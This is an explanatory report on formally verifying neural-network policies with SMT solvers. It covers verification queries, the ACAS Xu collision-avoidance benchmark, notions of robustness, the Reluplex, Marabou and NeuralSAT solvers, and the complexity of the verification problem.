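# Formal verification of neural networks with SMT solvers, and its use as a robustness measure for policies

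## Policies, properties and the question a verifier answers

Formal verification of neural networks uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained network behaves on every input in a chosen set. A verifier takes the network and a precise statement of the required behaviour, and either proves the statement or returns an input on which the network violates it. Many verifiers build on satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, programs that decide whether a logical formula about, for example, real numbers has a solution. Researchers also use the answers to measure robustness, roughly how well a network keeps behaving correctly when its inputs vary.

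For an ordinary program, verification can aim at functional correctness, a proof that the program computes a given mathematical function. Alan Turing gave such a proof in 1949 for a routine that computes factorials. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) explains why this aim is unrealistic for neural networks. People train a network to translate English to Hindi, for example, because nobody can write down the function it ought to compute. They can still state narrower requirements, called properties, such as that a robot must stay below a speed limit, and neural network verification checks these.

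### Networks that choose actions

A feed-forward network passes numbers through a sequence of layers. Each neuron multiplies the values from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds them up together with a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the sum. In a ReLU network that function is ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A neuron is active when z is positive, and then passes z on unchanged; otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0. With h₀ = x for the input, hidden layer k computes

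hₖ = ReLU(Wₖhₖ₋₁ + bₖ),

where Wₖ holds the weights and bₖ the biases. The output layer usually leaves out the ReLU.

A policy is a function, here a neural network, that maps what an agent (such as a robot, a vehicle or a player in a game) observes to the action it takes. Reinforcement learning trains policies by reward. At each step, the agent receives the current state and picks an action, and the environment responds with a new state and a numerical reward (Landers and Doryab, 2023, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification*). Training adjusts the network's weights to increase the return, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. In one common design, the deep Q-network, the network estimates the return that would follow from each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. A policy with a high average return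 can still choose a very bad action on some particular observation, especially one that seldom came up in training.

### The verification query

A verification query has three parts: a network N, a precondition P that picks out a set of inputs, and a postcondition Q that describes the forbidden output. The question is whether some input meets the precondition and produces the forbidden output:

does an x exist such that P(x) and Q(N(x))?

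If such an x exists, the query is SAT (satisfiable), and x is a counterexample to the property, because Q describes what must not happen. If none exists, the query is UNSAT (unsatisfiable), and the property holds for every input that meets P. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) defines the query and its two answers this way.

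A policy small enough to check by hand will serve as the running example. Two sensor readings, x₁ and x₂, each lie between 0 and 1. The network has two hidden neurons and computes the score

N(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

The agent accelerates if the score exceeds 0.5 and otherwise brakes. Suppose braking is correct everywhere in the box of possible readings. Then P is 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1, and Q is N(x₁, x₂) > 0.5.

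At (0.4, 0.5) both sums inside the ReLUs equal −0.1, so both neurons are inactive, the score is 0 and the agent brakes, as it should. At (1, 0) the first sum is 1 and the second is 0, so the score is 1 and the agent accelerates. The query is therefore SAT, and the counterexample (1, 0) shows that the policy violates its property.

Anyone can confirm a SAT answer by running the network on the counterexample. An UNSAT answer has no counterexample to check because it is a claim about every point in the region, so a reader has to trust either the verifier or a separate proof that it produces. The verifier can also time out before reaching either answer.

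The literature does not use "SAT", "UNSAT" and "postcondition" consistently. In this report, SAT always means that a counterexample exists. *Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli, 2021) uses the opposite convention, in which SAT means that the network respects the property and UNSAT means that it violates it. Landers and Doryab use "postcondition" for the required outputs, so that a property reads "for every input in X, the output lies in Y". *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) defines the postcondition as the set of unsafe outputs, but then gives an example in which it contains the safe ones.

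Tools exchange queries in a common language, VNN-LIB. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the language's second version. It too calls a query satisfiable when some input makes all its assertions true, and it requires each query to declare a number type. Many solvers treat a network as a function on the real numbers, but the deployed network runs in rounded floating-point arithmetic. Anyone who chooses the type "real" explicitly allows the solver to ignore this difference and accepts that the answer may be wrong as a result.

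### Why testing cannot settle the matter

A test evaluates the network at one input. The box in the running example contains infinitely many inputs, so passing any finite number of tests does not rule out a failure at an untested one. Digital inputs are finite in number, but five 32-bit inputs still allow about 10⁴⁸ combinations, which is too many to test.

Random testing can support a statistical claim, and a large campaign will probably find a common fault, but it may miss a rare one. If one simulated encounter in ten million triggers a fault, a campaign of 1.5 million independent encounters has an 86 per cent chance of missing it. The results also depend on which inputs are tested. In the running example, every reading with x₁ at or below 0.5 gives a score of at most 0.5, so a tester who samples only the left half of the box, however densely, sees the agent brake every time.

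In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) introduced an SMT solver built for ReLU networks. They report that earlier certification work on an aircraft collision-avoidance system had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, which they judged insufficient to show that a neural-network version of the system contained no faults.

### ACAS Xu, the field's standard example

ACAS Xu is the variant for unmanned aircraft of a family of airborne collision-avoidance systems. It observes one nearby aircraft, the intruder, and issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn is needed), weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn by 3.

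The ACAS Xu networks are policies trained by imitation rather than by trial and error. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes how they were made. Engineers modelled encounters as a decision process with penalties for collisions and needless alerts, and solved it by dynamic programming, which computes the value of each action in each state. The resulting table scored five advisories in each of 120 million discrete states, 600 million numbers in all. Even in this reduced form, it took up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for certified avionics. Julian and colleagues trained a network to imitate the table, which cut the storage by a factor of about 1,000.

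Trained with a loss function designed to preserve the table's choices, the network gave the same advisory as the table in 90 to 94 per cent of the states where the table called for a given turn. In simulation it still did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency, partly because a continuous function smooths out the jumps between grid points. Neither result bounds the network's behaviour at any particular point between its training states.

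Katz and colleagues worked with a later version that consists of 45 small networks. Of the seven state variables, the previous advisory takes five fixed values and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation takes nine, and each combination has its own network. The other five variables are the inputs. Each network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLU neurons in total, and outputs one score for each of the five advisories. The lowest score marks the best advisory, the opposite of the convention in Julian and colleagues' paper.

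One of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues wrote for these networks, φ₃, concerns a head-on encounter. In words, if the intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the network must not rate "clear of conflict" as the best advisory. The precondition is a box in the five inputs:

| Input | Meaning | Range in φ₃ |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | distance to the intruder, in feet | 1,500 to 1,800 |
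| θ | angle to the intruder from the aircraft's own heading, in radians | −0.06 to 0.06 |
| ψ | intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own, in radians | 3.10 or more (π is exactly opposite) |
| v_own | speed of the aircraft, in feet per second | 980 or more |
| v_int | speed of the intruder, in feet per second | 960 or more |

Write y_COC for the score of "clear of conflict" and y_WL, y_WR, y_SL and y_SR for the scores of the four turns. The forbidden output is that "clear of conflict" has the lowest score:

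Q(y): y_COC ≤ y_WL and y_COC ≤ y_WR and y_COC ≤ y_SL and y_COC ≤ y_SR.

Katz and colleagues checked φ₃ on 42 of the 45 networks and obtained UNSAT for each. So on those networks, no head-on encounter within the box of distances, angles and speeds makes "clear of conflict" the preferred advisory.

Their SAT results show how much a verdict depends on the wording of the property. The solver returned SAT for both φ₂ and φ₈. Property φ₂ requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-rated advisory when the intruder is distant and much slower, and it failed on 35 networks. Katz and colleagues later accepted this behaviour because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory and may therefore keep turning when the danger is remote. The counterexample to φ₈, however, exposed a real inconsistency between a network and the table. Simulations had also found this inconsistency,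 and retraining was to correct it.

ACAS Xu has been used as a benchmark ever since. Marzari and colleagues include it in their 2026 comparison of tools, though many methods now perform about equally well on it, and speed differences appear mainly on other policies.

### Three meanings of robustness

Papers on policies use the word "robust" for at least three different claims.

The most common property is that the action stays the same under small changes to the input. Katz and colleagues call a network δ-locally robust at a point x if it gives the same answer at every x′ whose coordinates each differ from those of x by at most δ. In *CROP*, a framework for certifying policies, Wu, Li and colleagues (2021) turn the same idea into a quantity, the largest perturbation size ε̄ such that π(s + d) = π(s) for every perturbation d of length at most ε̄, where π is the policy and s the state. Neither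 definition requires the action to be a good one. In the running example, if each coordinate of the reading (1, 0) shifts by up to 0.2 and the reading stays inside the box, the score never falls below 0.6, so the agent always accelerates, even though that is the wrong action at every one of these points.

A different claim is that the action stays acceptable over a whole region, which may be large. The property then has to state which actions are acceptable. Corsi and colleagues favour properties of this type, such as "if there is an obstacle close to the right, never turn right", because a designer can write them without knowing the ideal action in every situation. An acceptable policy may change its action within the region. For example, property φ₈ for ACAS Xu allows either "clear of conflict" or "weak left", so a network that switches between the two satisfies φ₈ but fails a stability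 test wherever it switches. Marzari and colleagues point out that the stability and acceptability claims coincide when the region is a small neighbourhood of one state and the action chosen there is the only safe one.

Both of these concern a single decision. A policy makes a long series of them, and what its owner usually cares about is whether the agent keeps performing over a whole run. Wu and colleagues define this by letting an adversary perturb each observation by some dₜ of length at most ε. The perturbed return is

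J_ε(π) = Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, π(sₜ + dₜ)),

where R is the reward, and a certificate is a number that J_ε(π) provably never falls below. The perturbation affects only what the agent observes, and the environment moves on from the true state sₜ. But a changed action leads to a different next state, so the effects of one bad decision carry over to later ones. Such a certificate also depends on how one scores a run. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) replaces the plain return with a utility that can give extra weight to bad runs. In its experiments, training a policy to be more averse to risk at first raised the certified bound and then lowered it, as the policy became too cautious.

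The robustness of single decisions does not directly determine the robustness of a run. Marzari and colleagues warn that a policy can be locally robust at every step and still violate safety over a long horizon through compounding errors. This is clearest for continuous actions such as a steering angle, where each step may tolerate a small deviation and the deviations accumulate. With a short list of discrete actions, a run stays the same if perturbations never change the chosen action, but that run may still end in a collision. Conversely, an agent may switch actions often under perturbation and lose almost no reward if those actions lead to similar states. Katz and colleagues did not claim to have shown that aircraft following the networks' advisories avoid collisions, and left that question to future work.

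### From a verdict to a number

A verdict is one bit, which is often too little information to compare policies. For example, a second version of the braking policy might accelerate only when the score exceeds 0.99. All its mistakes would lie in a thin strip where x₁ is above 0.99, while the original policy's mistakes extend over much of the right half of the box, but the verdict on both would be SAT. Corsi and colleagues found that this usually happens with properties that cover large regions. Trained policies rarely satisfy them at every point, so a plain verifier returns "violated" for good and bad policies alike.

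Verdicts can, however, be combined into a number. Repeating a query on larger and smaller neighbourhoods of a state shows how far the input must move before the decision changes. Dividing the region into pieces and checking each gives an estimate of the share that violates the property, which Corsi and colleagues call the violation rate. Either number can separate the two braking policies, but the harm a violation does also depends on how often the agent encounters it. A counterexample at (1, 0) does no harm if the agent never meets that reading, while a tiny violating region does a great deal if the agent passes through it on every run. A number built from verdicts therefore measures a policy's robustness only if it predicts which of two policies fails less often, or loses less reward, when each runs in its environment with disturbed observations. This leaves the question of which numbers,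 if any, predict that.

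## How SMT solvers decide questions about ReLU networks

A robustness measure based on verification is calculated from a solver's answers to individual questions, and even one answer can take hours to compute. Reluplex, the solver built by Katz and colleagues, handled networks about ten times larger than earlier tools could. Like other SMT solvers, it combines a search over true-or-false choices with a procedure for arithmetic.

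### A search combined with arithmetic

An SMT formula uses "and", "or" and "not" to join statements from some theory, here linear inequalities over the real numbers. Take for example

(u ≥ 3 or v ≥ 3) and u + v ≤ 4 and v ≤ 2.

The solver first treats each inequality as a true-or-false variable, ignoring the arithmetic. The last two inequalities must be true, and so must at least one of the two in the bracket. Suppose the solver sets v ≥ 3 to true. It passes its chosen inequalities to a theory solver, a procedure that handles only lists of inequalities that must all hold at once. The theory solver finds that v ≥ 3 contradicts v ≤ 2, so the search goes back and sets v ≥ 3 to false. Now only u ≥ 3 can make the bracket true. The theory solver finds values that work, such as u = 3 and v = 0, so the answer is SAT.

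The search half of this procedure dates from the early 1960s and is called DPLL, after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland. It works on clauses, which are lists of alternatives, at least one of which must be true. DPLL picks a value for a variable and then looks for clauses in which every alternative but one is already false. The remaining alternative must be true, and setting it may force others, a process called unit propagation. If this leads to a contradiction, the search undoes a choice and tries the opposite. DPLL(T) combines this search with a solver for a theory T. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, describe it as the algorithm behind modern SMT solvers such as Z3 and CVC4.

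For linear arithmetic, the theory solver is usually the simplex method. It keeps a list of equations, a lower and an upper bound for each variable, and a current value for each variable. Each equation expresses one variable in terms of others, as in s = u + v. The current values always satisfy the equations, but some may lie outside their bounds. If s is below its lower bound, simplex looks for a variable on the right-hand side that can change in the direction that increases s without leaving its own bounds. It then pivots, which means rearranging the equation so that the two variables change places, and sets s to its lower bound. If no variable on the right can change this way, the constraints have no solution. For instance, s cannot reach 3 if u and v are both at upper bounds of 1. Once every variable lies within its bounds, the current values are a solution.

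### A network as equations and alternatives

In the running example, write b₁ and b₂ for the sums that enter the two ReLUs, f₁ and f₂ for the values that come out, and y for the score:

b₁ = x₁ − x₂

b₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1

y = f₁ + f₂.

Simplex can handle these equations directly, along with the box of possible readings and any linear condition on the score. It cannot handle the link between each b and its f, which is an either/or:

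(b ≥ 0 and f = b) or (b ≤ 0 and f = 0).

A network with n ReLUs becomes a list of linear constraints plus n either-or constraints, one for each ReLU. Choosing a side for every ReLU leaves a purely linear problem, but there are 2ⁿ ways to choose, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for the 300 ReLUs of an ACAS Xu network. Katz and colleagues observed that this growth occurs in practice when a general-purpose solver receives the either-or constraints as ordinary "or" statements.

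A solver rarely has to visit all the combinations. Suppose the question is whether the braking policy's score can ever reach 1.2. Before any case split, the solver knows only that b₁ and b₂ are each at most 1 in the box. Then f₁ and f₂ are each at most 1 too, so the score is at most 2, which leaves the question open. Splitting on the first ReLU, and then on the second where necessary, gives three leaves:

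| Case | Score in this case | Why it stays below 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| First ReLU inactive | ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | x₁ + x₂ is at most 2, so the score is at most 1 |
| First active, second inactive | x₁ − x₂ | x₁ is at most 1 and x₂ at least 0, so the score is at most 1 |
| Both active | 2x₁ − 1 | x₁ is at most 1, so the score is at most 1 |

No leaf contains a solution, so the answer is UNSAT, meaning that no reading gives a score of 1.2. The first leaf covers two of the four combinations, because the score cannot exceed 1 there whether or not the second ReLU is active. Practical verifiers save most of their time by closing branches like this before splitting on every ReLU.

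### Early attempts

Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella used SMT solvers on neural networks in 2010. Their networks had sigmoid activations, which are smooth S-shaped curves, so they approximated each curve with straight pieces and gave the result to an existing solver. If the solver returned a counterexample that the real network did not reproduce, they refined the approximation and tried again. Kuper, Katz and colleagues (2018) report in *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* that this early work handled fewer than ten neurons. By 2012, Pulina and Tacchella could handle at most 20 hidden neurons.

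Another line of work avoided the case splits. In 2016 Osbert Bastani and co-workers examined neighbourhoods small enough that no ReLU changes state within them. The network is linear on such a neighbourhood, so an ordinary linear solver suffices, but the method does not extend to larger regions, where ReLUs change state.

In 2017, Reluplex and Rüdiger Ehlers's tool Planet both handled larger regions. According to Duong and colleagues, both tools take the ReLU alternatives out of the true-or-false part of the formula and give them to the theory solver, which triggers a case split only when necessary.

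### How Reluplex works

The name Reluplex combines "ReLU" and "simplex". Ordinary simplex lets variables temporarily violate their bounds and repairs them one at a time. Katz and colleagues extended this to ReLUs by treating each ReLU's input b and output f as separate variables and letting f temporarily differ from max(0, b). The solver repeats the following steps.

1. If a variable is out of bounds, fix it with the usual simplex pivots.
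2. If all variables are within bounds but some ReLU is broken, meaning that f differs from max(0, b), repair it by changing either b or f. This may push another variable out of bounds, which sends the solver back to step 1.
3. If the same ReLU has needed repair too often, split on it. One subquery adds the bound b ≥ 0 and the other adds b ≤ 0.
4. If nothing is out of bounds and nothing is broken, answer SAT. If every branch has ended in a contradiction, answer UNSAT.

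The braking policy shows the first two steps at work. Ask whether its score can reach 0.6, and start with both readings at 0:

| Stage | x₁ | x₂ | b₁ | f₁ | b₂ | f₂ | y | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.6 |
| Raise y by raising f₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | −1 | 0 | 0.6 | f₁ should equal max(0, b₁) = 0 |
| Raise b₁ by raising x₁ | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | nothing |

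The solver has found the counterexample (0.6, 0) without any case splits. The values in the second row do not match any real run of the network, because the first ReLU cannot output 0.6 when its input is 0. The solver still uses that intermediate state to determine which way to move x₁.

If the target is 1.2, the repairs never succeed. Raising f₁ and then b₁ to 1.2 pushes x₁ above its limit of 1. Bringing x₁ back to 1 also lowers b₁ to 1, so f₁ must drop to 1 and f₂ must supply the missing 0.2. That breaks the second ReLU. The solver repairs it by raising x₂ to 0.2, but this lowers b₁ to 0.8 and breaks the first ReLU again. Katz and colleagues allowed five repairs per ReLU before splitting, a limit that worked well in their trials. Because repairs are limited and there are finitely many ReLUs, the procedure always terminates, and they proved that it is sound and complete.

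### Avoiding splits by tightening bounds

The solver can also derive new bounds from the simplex equations, regardless of the variables' current values. In the query about 1.2, f₂ is at most 1 and y = f₁ + f₂ must be at least 1.2, so f₁ is at least 0.2. By the same reasoning, f₂ is also at least 0.2. A ReLU with a positive output must be active, so the solver can fix both ReLUs as active without splitting on either. The equations then reduce to y = 2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1. This contradicts y ≥ 1.2, so the solver can settle the query without the three-leaf tree.

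On the ACAS Xu networks, Katz and colleagues also found that after splits on about 10 per cent of the ReLUs, tighter bounds often determined whether each of the others was active or inactive. Tightening takes time, so their program did a little tightening after every pivot and a thorough round only once every few thousand pivots.

Contradictory bounds can also help the solver identify which split led to the contradiction. Suppose the solver has made eight nested splits and then derives a lower bound for a variable that exceeds its upper bound. If the contradiction depends on no split after the fifth, the solver can undo the last three at once without first trying their alternatives.

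Most SMT solvers compute with exact fractions, but Katz and colleagues used floating-point numbers because a large query can need millions of pivots and exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. Every 5,000 pivots, their program measured the accumulated rounding error and rebuilt its equations from the originals if the error exceeded 10⁻⁶. They acknowledged that this safeguard raises confidence in an answer but does not guarantee that the answer is correct.

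### Results on ACAS Xu

Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on two of the ACAS Xu networks. They used eight simple queries, each about whether one output could reach a given value, and allowed four hours for each. All eight queries were satisfiable (SAT).

| Solver | Type | Queries solved out of 8 | Time per solved query |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVC4 | SMT | 0 | – |
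| Z3 | SMT | 0 | – |
| Yices | SMT | 2 | 1 and 37 seconds |
| MathSat | SMT | 2 | 34 and 163 minutes |
| Gurobi | mixed-integer programming | 3 | 1 second |
| Reluplex | SMT with ReLU support | 8 | 2 to 93 seconds |

Gurobi is a commercial optimiser that represents each ReLU's state with a variable restricted to 0 or 1. According to its logs, it answered immediately when it could avoid case splits and timed out when it could not. The comparison was narrow and included no UNSAT queries. The encoding for Gurobi also used "a very large positive constant" where later work computes a limit for each neuron, and loose limits make such problems harder to solve. The comparison does show that standard SMT solvers of the time were unsuited to these networks.

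The main experiment covered ten properties. Some applied to nearly all the networks and others to a single one, which made 171 queries.

| Property | Requirement | Networks | Result | Total time | Case splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ₁ | score of "clear of conflict" stays under a threshold if the intruder is distant and much slower | 45 | 41 UNSAT, 4 timeouts | 110 hours | 1,522,384 |
| φ₂ | "clear of conflict" is not the worst-rated advisory in a similar situation | 36 | 1 UNSAT, 35 SAT | 23 hours | 372,903 |
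| φ₃ | not "clear of conflict" if the intruder is ahead and approaching | 42 | 42 UNSAT | 7.8 hours | 52,080 |
| φ₄ | not "clear of conflict" if the intruder is ahead and flying away more slowly | 42 | 42 UNSAT | 3.5 hours | 23,940 |
| φ₅ | "strong right" if the intruder is near and approaching from the left | 1 | UNSAT | 5.4 hours | 58,914 |
| φ₆ | "clear of conflict" if the intruder is far away | 1 | UNSAT | 50 hours | 548,496 |
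| φ₇ | no strong turn if vertical separation is large | 1 | timeout | – | – |
| φ₈ | "clear of conflict" or "weak left" after an earlier "weak left" | 1 | SAT | 11 hours | 116,697 |
| φ₉ | "strong left" for a nearby intruder, even after "weak right" | 1 | UNSAT | 28 hours | 227,002 |
| φ₁₀ | "clear of conflict" for a distant intruder, on another network | 1 | UNSAT | 5.5 hours | 88,520 |

The 166 answered queries took about ten days of computing, or nearly an hour and a half each on average. A proof of φ₄ took five minutes per network on average, the proof of φ₆ took two days, and the solver ran out of time on φ₇. The networks are all the same size, but the properties cover very different input regions. Property φ₄ covers a narrow set of encounters with the intruder straight ahead, while φ₇ covers every distance, angle and speed in its network's input range. Over a large region, many more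 ReLUs can be in either state, and the solver may have to split on each of them.

The number of splits was still far below 2³⁰⁰. Property φ₃ needed about 1,240 splits per network, and its deepest chain of nested splits averaged 22 levels. The deepest chain for any property, on φ₈, reached only 69 of the 300 ReLUs.

The same solver can also test whether a decision is stable around a single point, which gives one of the robustness measures covered in a later section. The stronger claim that no two nearby inputs anywhere produce very different outputs was much harder to prove. Katz and colleagues encoded two copies of the network, which doubled the number of ReLUs, and could no longer restrict the inputs to a small region. They completed such proofs only for small networks.

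Kuper and colleagues concluded that a network's design affects how easy it is to verify. In their early experiments, networks with many small layers were generally easier to verify than networks with a few large ones. Dividing ACAS Xu into 45 networks also made verification easier, although its engineers had done this because of hardware limits.

### Marabou

Marabou, released in 2019, started as a new implementation of Reluplex with its own simplex engine. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes how much the tool has changed since then.

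The biggest change from Reluplex to Marabou 2.0 is in what the solver does between splits. Reluplex repairs one broken ReLU at a time and, as with the target of 1.2, one repair may undo another. Marabou 2.0 uses a procedure called DeepSoI (SoI stands for "sum of infeasibilities"), which adds up how badly the current values violate all the ReLUs and searches for values that reduce this total. In the middle row of the repair table above, f₁ is 0.6 and should be 0, so that ReLU contributes a violation of 0.6. A total of zero means that the values describe a real run of the network, and hence a counterexample. If the search does not bring the total to zero, the solver splits on the ReLU that affects the total most. Wu, Isac and colleagues state that DeepSoI provably converges to a solution if one exists, and that it consistently beat the Reluplex procedure in practice.

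Marabou 2.0 also makes much more use of the network's structure. The simplex algorithm works on a long list of equations that doesn't record the network's layers. A separate component of Marabou 2.0 reconstructs the layers and computes limits for each neuron, layer by layer, from the limits on the inputs. It repeats this after every split, when the limits are tighter, and passes the results back to the search. The tool offers seven such analyses, which differ in precision and in how much computation they need.

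Other changes save work inside the solver. Case splits used to add equations, which forced simplex to rebuild its tables. The new version creates extra variables in advance so that a split only changes a bound, which more than halved the simplex engine's running time. Marabou can also divide a query among several processors. For networks with at most ten inputs, it by default splits the input region into smaller boxes and assigns each to an idle processor. This suits many policies, which often take only a few numbers as input. For networks with more inputs, it divides the query by ReLU states.

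Wu, Isac and colleagues timed the new version of Marabou against an early one on 745 queries from four applications, with one processor core and an hour for each query. The new version was at least twice as fast on 428 of them and at least ten times as fast on 263. Median memory use fell from 604 to 57 megabytes. These gains show that improving the algorithm can matter as much as faster hardware, though the test did not compare Marabou with competing tools.

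Users can now ask more kinds of questions too. Marabou 2.0 accepts more than ten kinds of non-linear function and lets users add their own linear constraints. One group used it to check whether users of Decima, a policy that schedules jobs on a computing cluster, could get a job scheduled earlier by misstating its resource requirements. Marabou proved this impossible for the great majority of the job profiles they examined, and for some it found a misstatement that worked. It can also produce a proof certificate with an UNSAT answer, which the next section discusses.

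### Learning from conflicts

When Reluplex reaches a contradiction, it can jump back over irrelevant splits, but it may meet the same contradiction again in another part of the search tree. Solvers for purely Boolean problems have avoided this since the 1990s through conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). After each contradiction, the solver identifies the choices that caused it and adds a clause that forbids that combination. Duong and colleagues argue that verifiers which leave case splits to the theory solver, as Planet and Reluplex do, lose much of this benefit. In 2024 Marabou's developers were still adding clause learning to their tool.

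Duong and colleagues built NeuralSAT, which gives each hidden neuron a Boolean variable that is true if the neuron is active. The program chooses a neuron and a state for it, propagates the consequences through its clauses, and calls a theory solver. The theory solver checks the linear constraints for a contradiction, then computes limits on the output to see whether the forbidden output is still possible. It also identifies neurons that can now have only one state and returns them to the search.

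A small example from their paper shows how the program learns a clause. Suppose it already knows four facts about five neurons:

1. If neuron 1 is active, neuron 2 is active.
2. If neuron 1 is active and neuron 5 is inactive, neuron 3 is active.
3. If neuron 2 is active, neuron 4 is active.
4. Neurons 3 and 4 are not both active.

The third choice in the search makes neuron 5 inactive, the fourth and fifth concern other neurons, and the sixth makes neuron 1 active. Facts 1 and 3 then force neurons 2 and 4 to be active, and fact 2 forces neuron 3 to be active, which contradicts fact 4.

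To find the cause, the program starts from the violated fact and replaces each forced state with the reason for it:

- Fact 4 reads "3 is inactive or 4 is inactive".
- Neuron 3 was active because of fact 2, which gives "4 is inactive, or 1 is inactive, or 5 is active".
- Neuron 4 was active because of fact 3, which gives "2 is inactive, or 1 is inactive, or 5 is active".
- Neuron 2 was active because of fact 1, which leaves "1 is inactive or 5 is active".

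The last line is the learned clause. It does not mention the fourth and fifth choices, so the program returns directly to the third. Neuron 5 is still inactive there, and the new clause immediately forces neuron 1 to be inactive. In every later branch where neuron 5 is inactive, the program can set neuron 1 to inactive without exploring the case again. The clause follows from the query, so adding it never changes the answer.

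Learned clauses also make restarts useful. An unlucky early choice of neurons can trap a search in a large, unproductive part of the tree, so NeuralSAT restarts after, for example, 300 search nodes or 50 seconds and chooses neurons in a different order. It keeps the clauses it learned before the restart, whereas a verifier without clause learning would gain only the new order.

Duong and colleagues report that NeuralSAT solved 53 per cent more problems on one difficult benchmark with clause learning and restarts than with neither. NeuralSAT also clearly outperformed the version of Marabou they tested, but this is weaker evidence for clause learning because the two tools also compute bounds differently.

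### Why the worst case stays hard

All these techniques reduce the number of cases in practice, but none removes the exponential worst case. Katz and colleagues argued in 2017 that the verification problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time that grows only as a power of the input's length. An NP-complete problem is one of the hardest in NP, because a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in the class.

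*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired gaps in Katz and colleagues' argument. One half of the proof has to show that a SAT answer has a short certificate. Katz and colleagues proposed the counterexample itself, but they did not rule out that every counterexample might need an enormous number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used a list that marks each ReLU as active or inactive. Given this list, only a linear problem remains, which computers can solve quickly. It follows that a short counterexample also exists, and that verification is fast for any family of networks with a fixed number of ReLUs, however many inputs or linear neurons they have.

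The other half shows that verification is at least as hard as 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses with three alternatives each. The idea is to build a network that evaluates the clauses. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. Then 1 − x computes "not x", and

1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃)

equals 1 if at least one of the three inputs is 1, and 0 if all are 0. A last neuron adds up the results for all the clauses. Sälzer and Lange illustrate this with the formula

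(X₀ or X₁ or X₂) and (not X₀ or X₁ or not X₂) and (not X₁ or X₂ or X₃).

The input (0, 1, 1, 0) satisfies all three clauses, so the network outputs 3. The input (0, 1, 0, 0) fails the last clause and gives 2. If every input must be exactly 0 or 1, a verifier that decides whether the output can equal 3 therefore also decides whether the formula has a solution.

A network accepts any real number, though, so the construction has to exclude values such as 0.5. Katz and colleagues added a small subnetwork for this purpose, with a tiny constant ε:

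ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε).

They required its output to lie between 0 and ε and claimed that this holds only for x close to 0 or 1. But at x = 0.5 both terms are 0, so the forbidden value passes the test. Sälzer and Lange replaced the subnetwork with

ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½,

which equals the distance from x to ½, minus ½. This is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and nowhere else, so requiring an output of 0 leaves only the two intended values.

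They also showed that the problem is hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights and biases are restricted to zero, one positive value and one negative value. Engineers therefore cannot rule out the worst case just by keeping a policy shallow or its weights simple. NP-completeness does not predict how long a solver will take on any particular network, because the hard cases encode logical puzzles, and a trained policy on a modest input region may look nothing like them.

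### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-completeness does not determine how slow the worst case must be. Since 1999 many researchers had relied on a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2ᶜⁿ on formulas with n variables. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave a separate refutation a day later. Both results have machine-checked proofs, and both algorithms also count a formula's solutions.

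The refutation removes an argument for a lower bound on verification time. Sälzer and Lange's single-layer construction turns a formula with n variables and m clauses into a network with 2n + m ReLUs, and a standard result lets one assume m is proportional to n. If 3-SAT had needed exponential time, verification would therefore have needed time exponential in the number of ReLUs. It may still need that much time, since a failed hypothesis does not make its consequences false, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). NP-completeness still holds because it never depended on the hypothesis, and whether P equals NP remains open.

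The new algorithm does not by itself give a faster verifier. It solves 3-SAT and versions with longer clauses, so a verification query would first have to be translated into such a formula. Representing a network's real-number arithmetic with true-or-false variables takes many variables for each ReLU, which can cancel the gain in the exponent. Fortnow describes the same obstacle for the travelling salesman problem, where the best known algorithm still takes roughly 2ⁿ steps.

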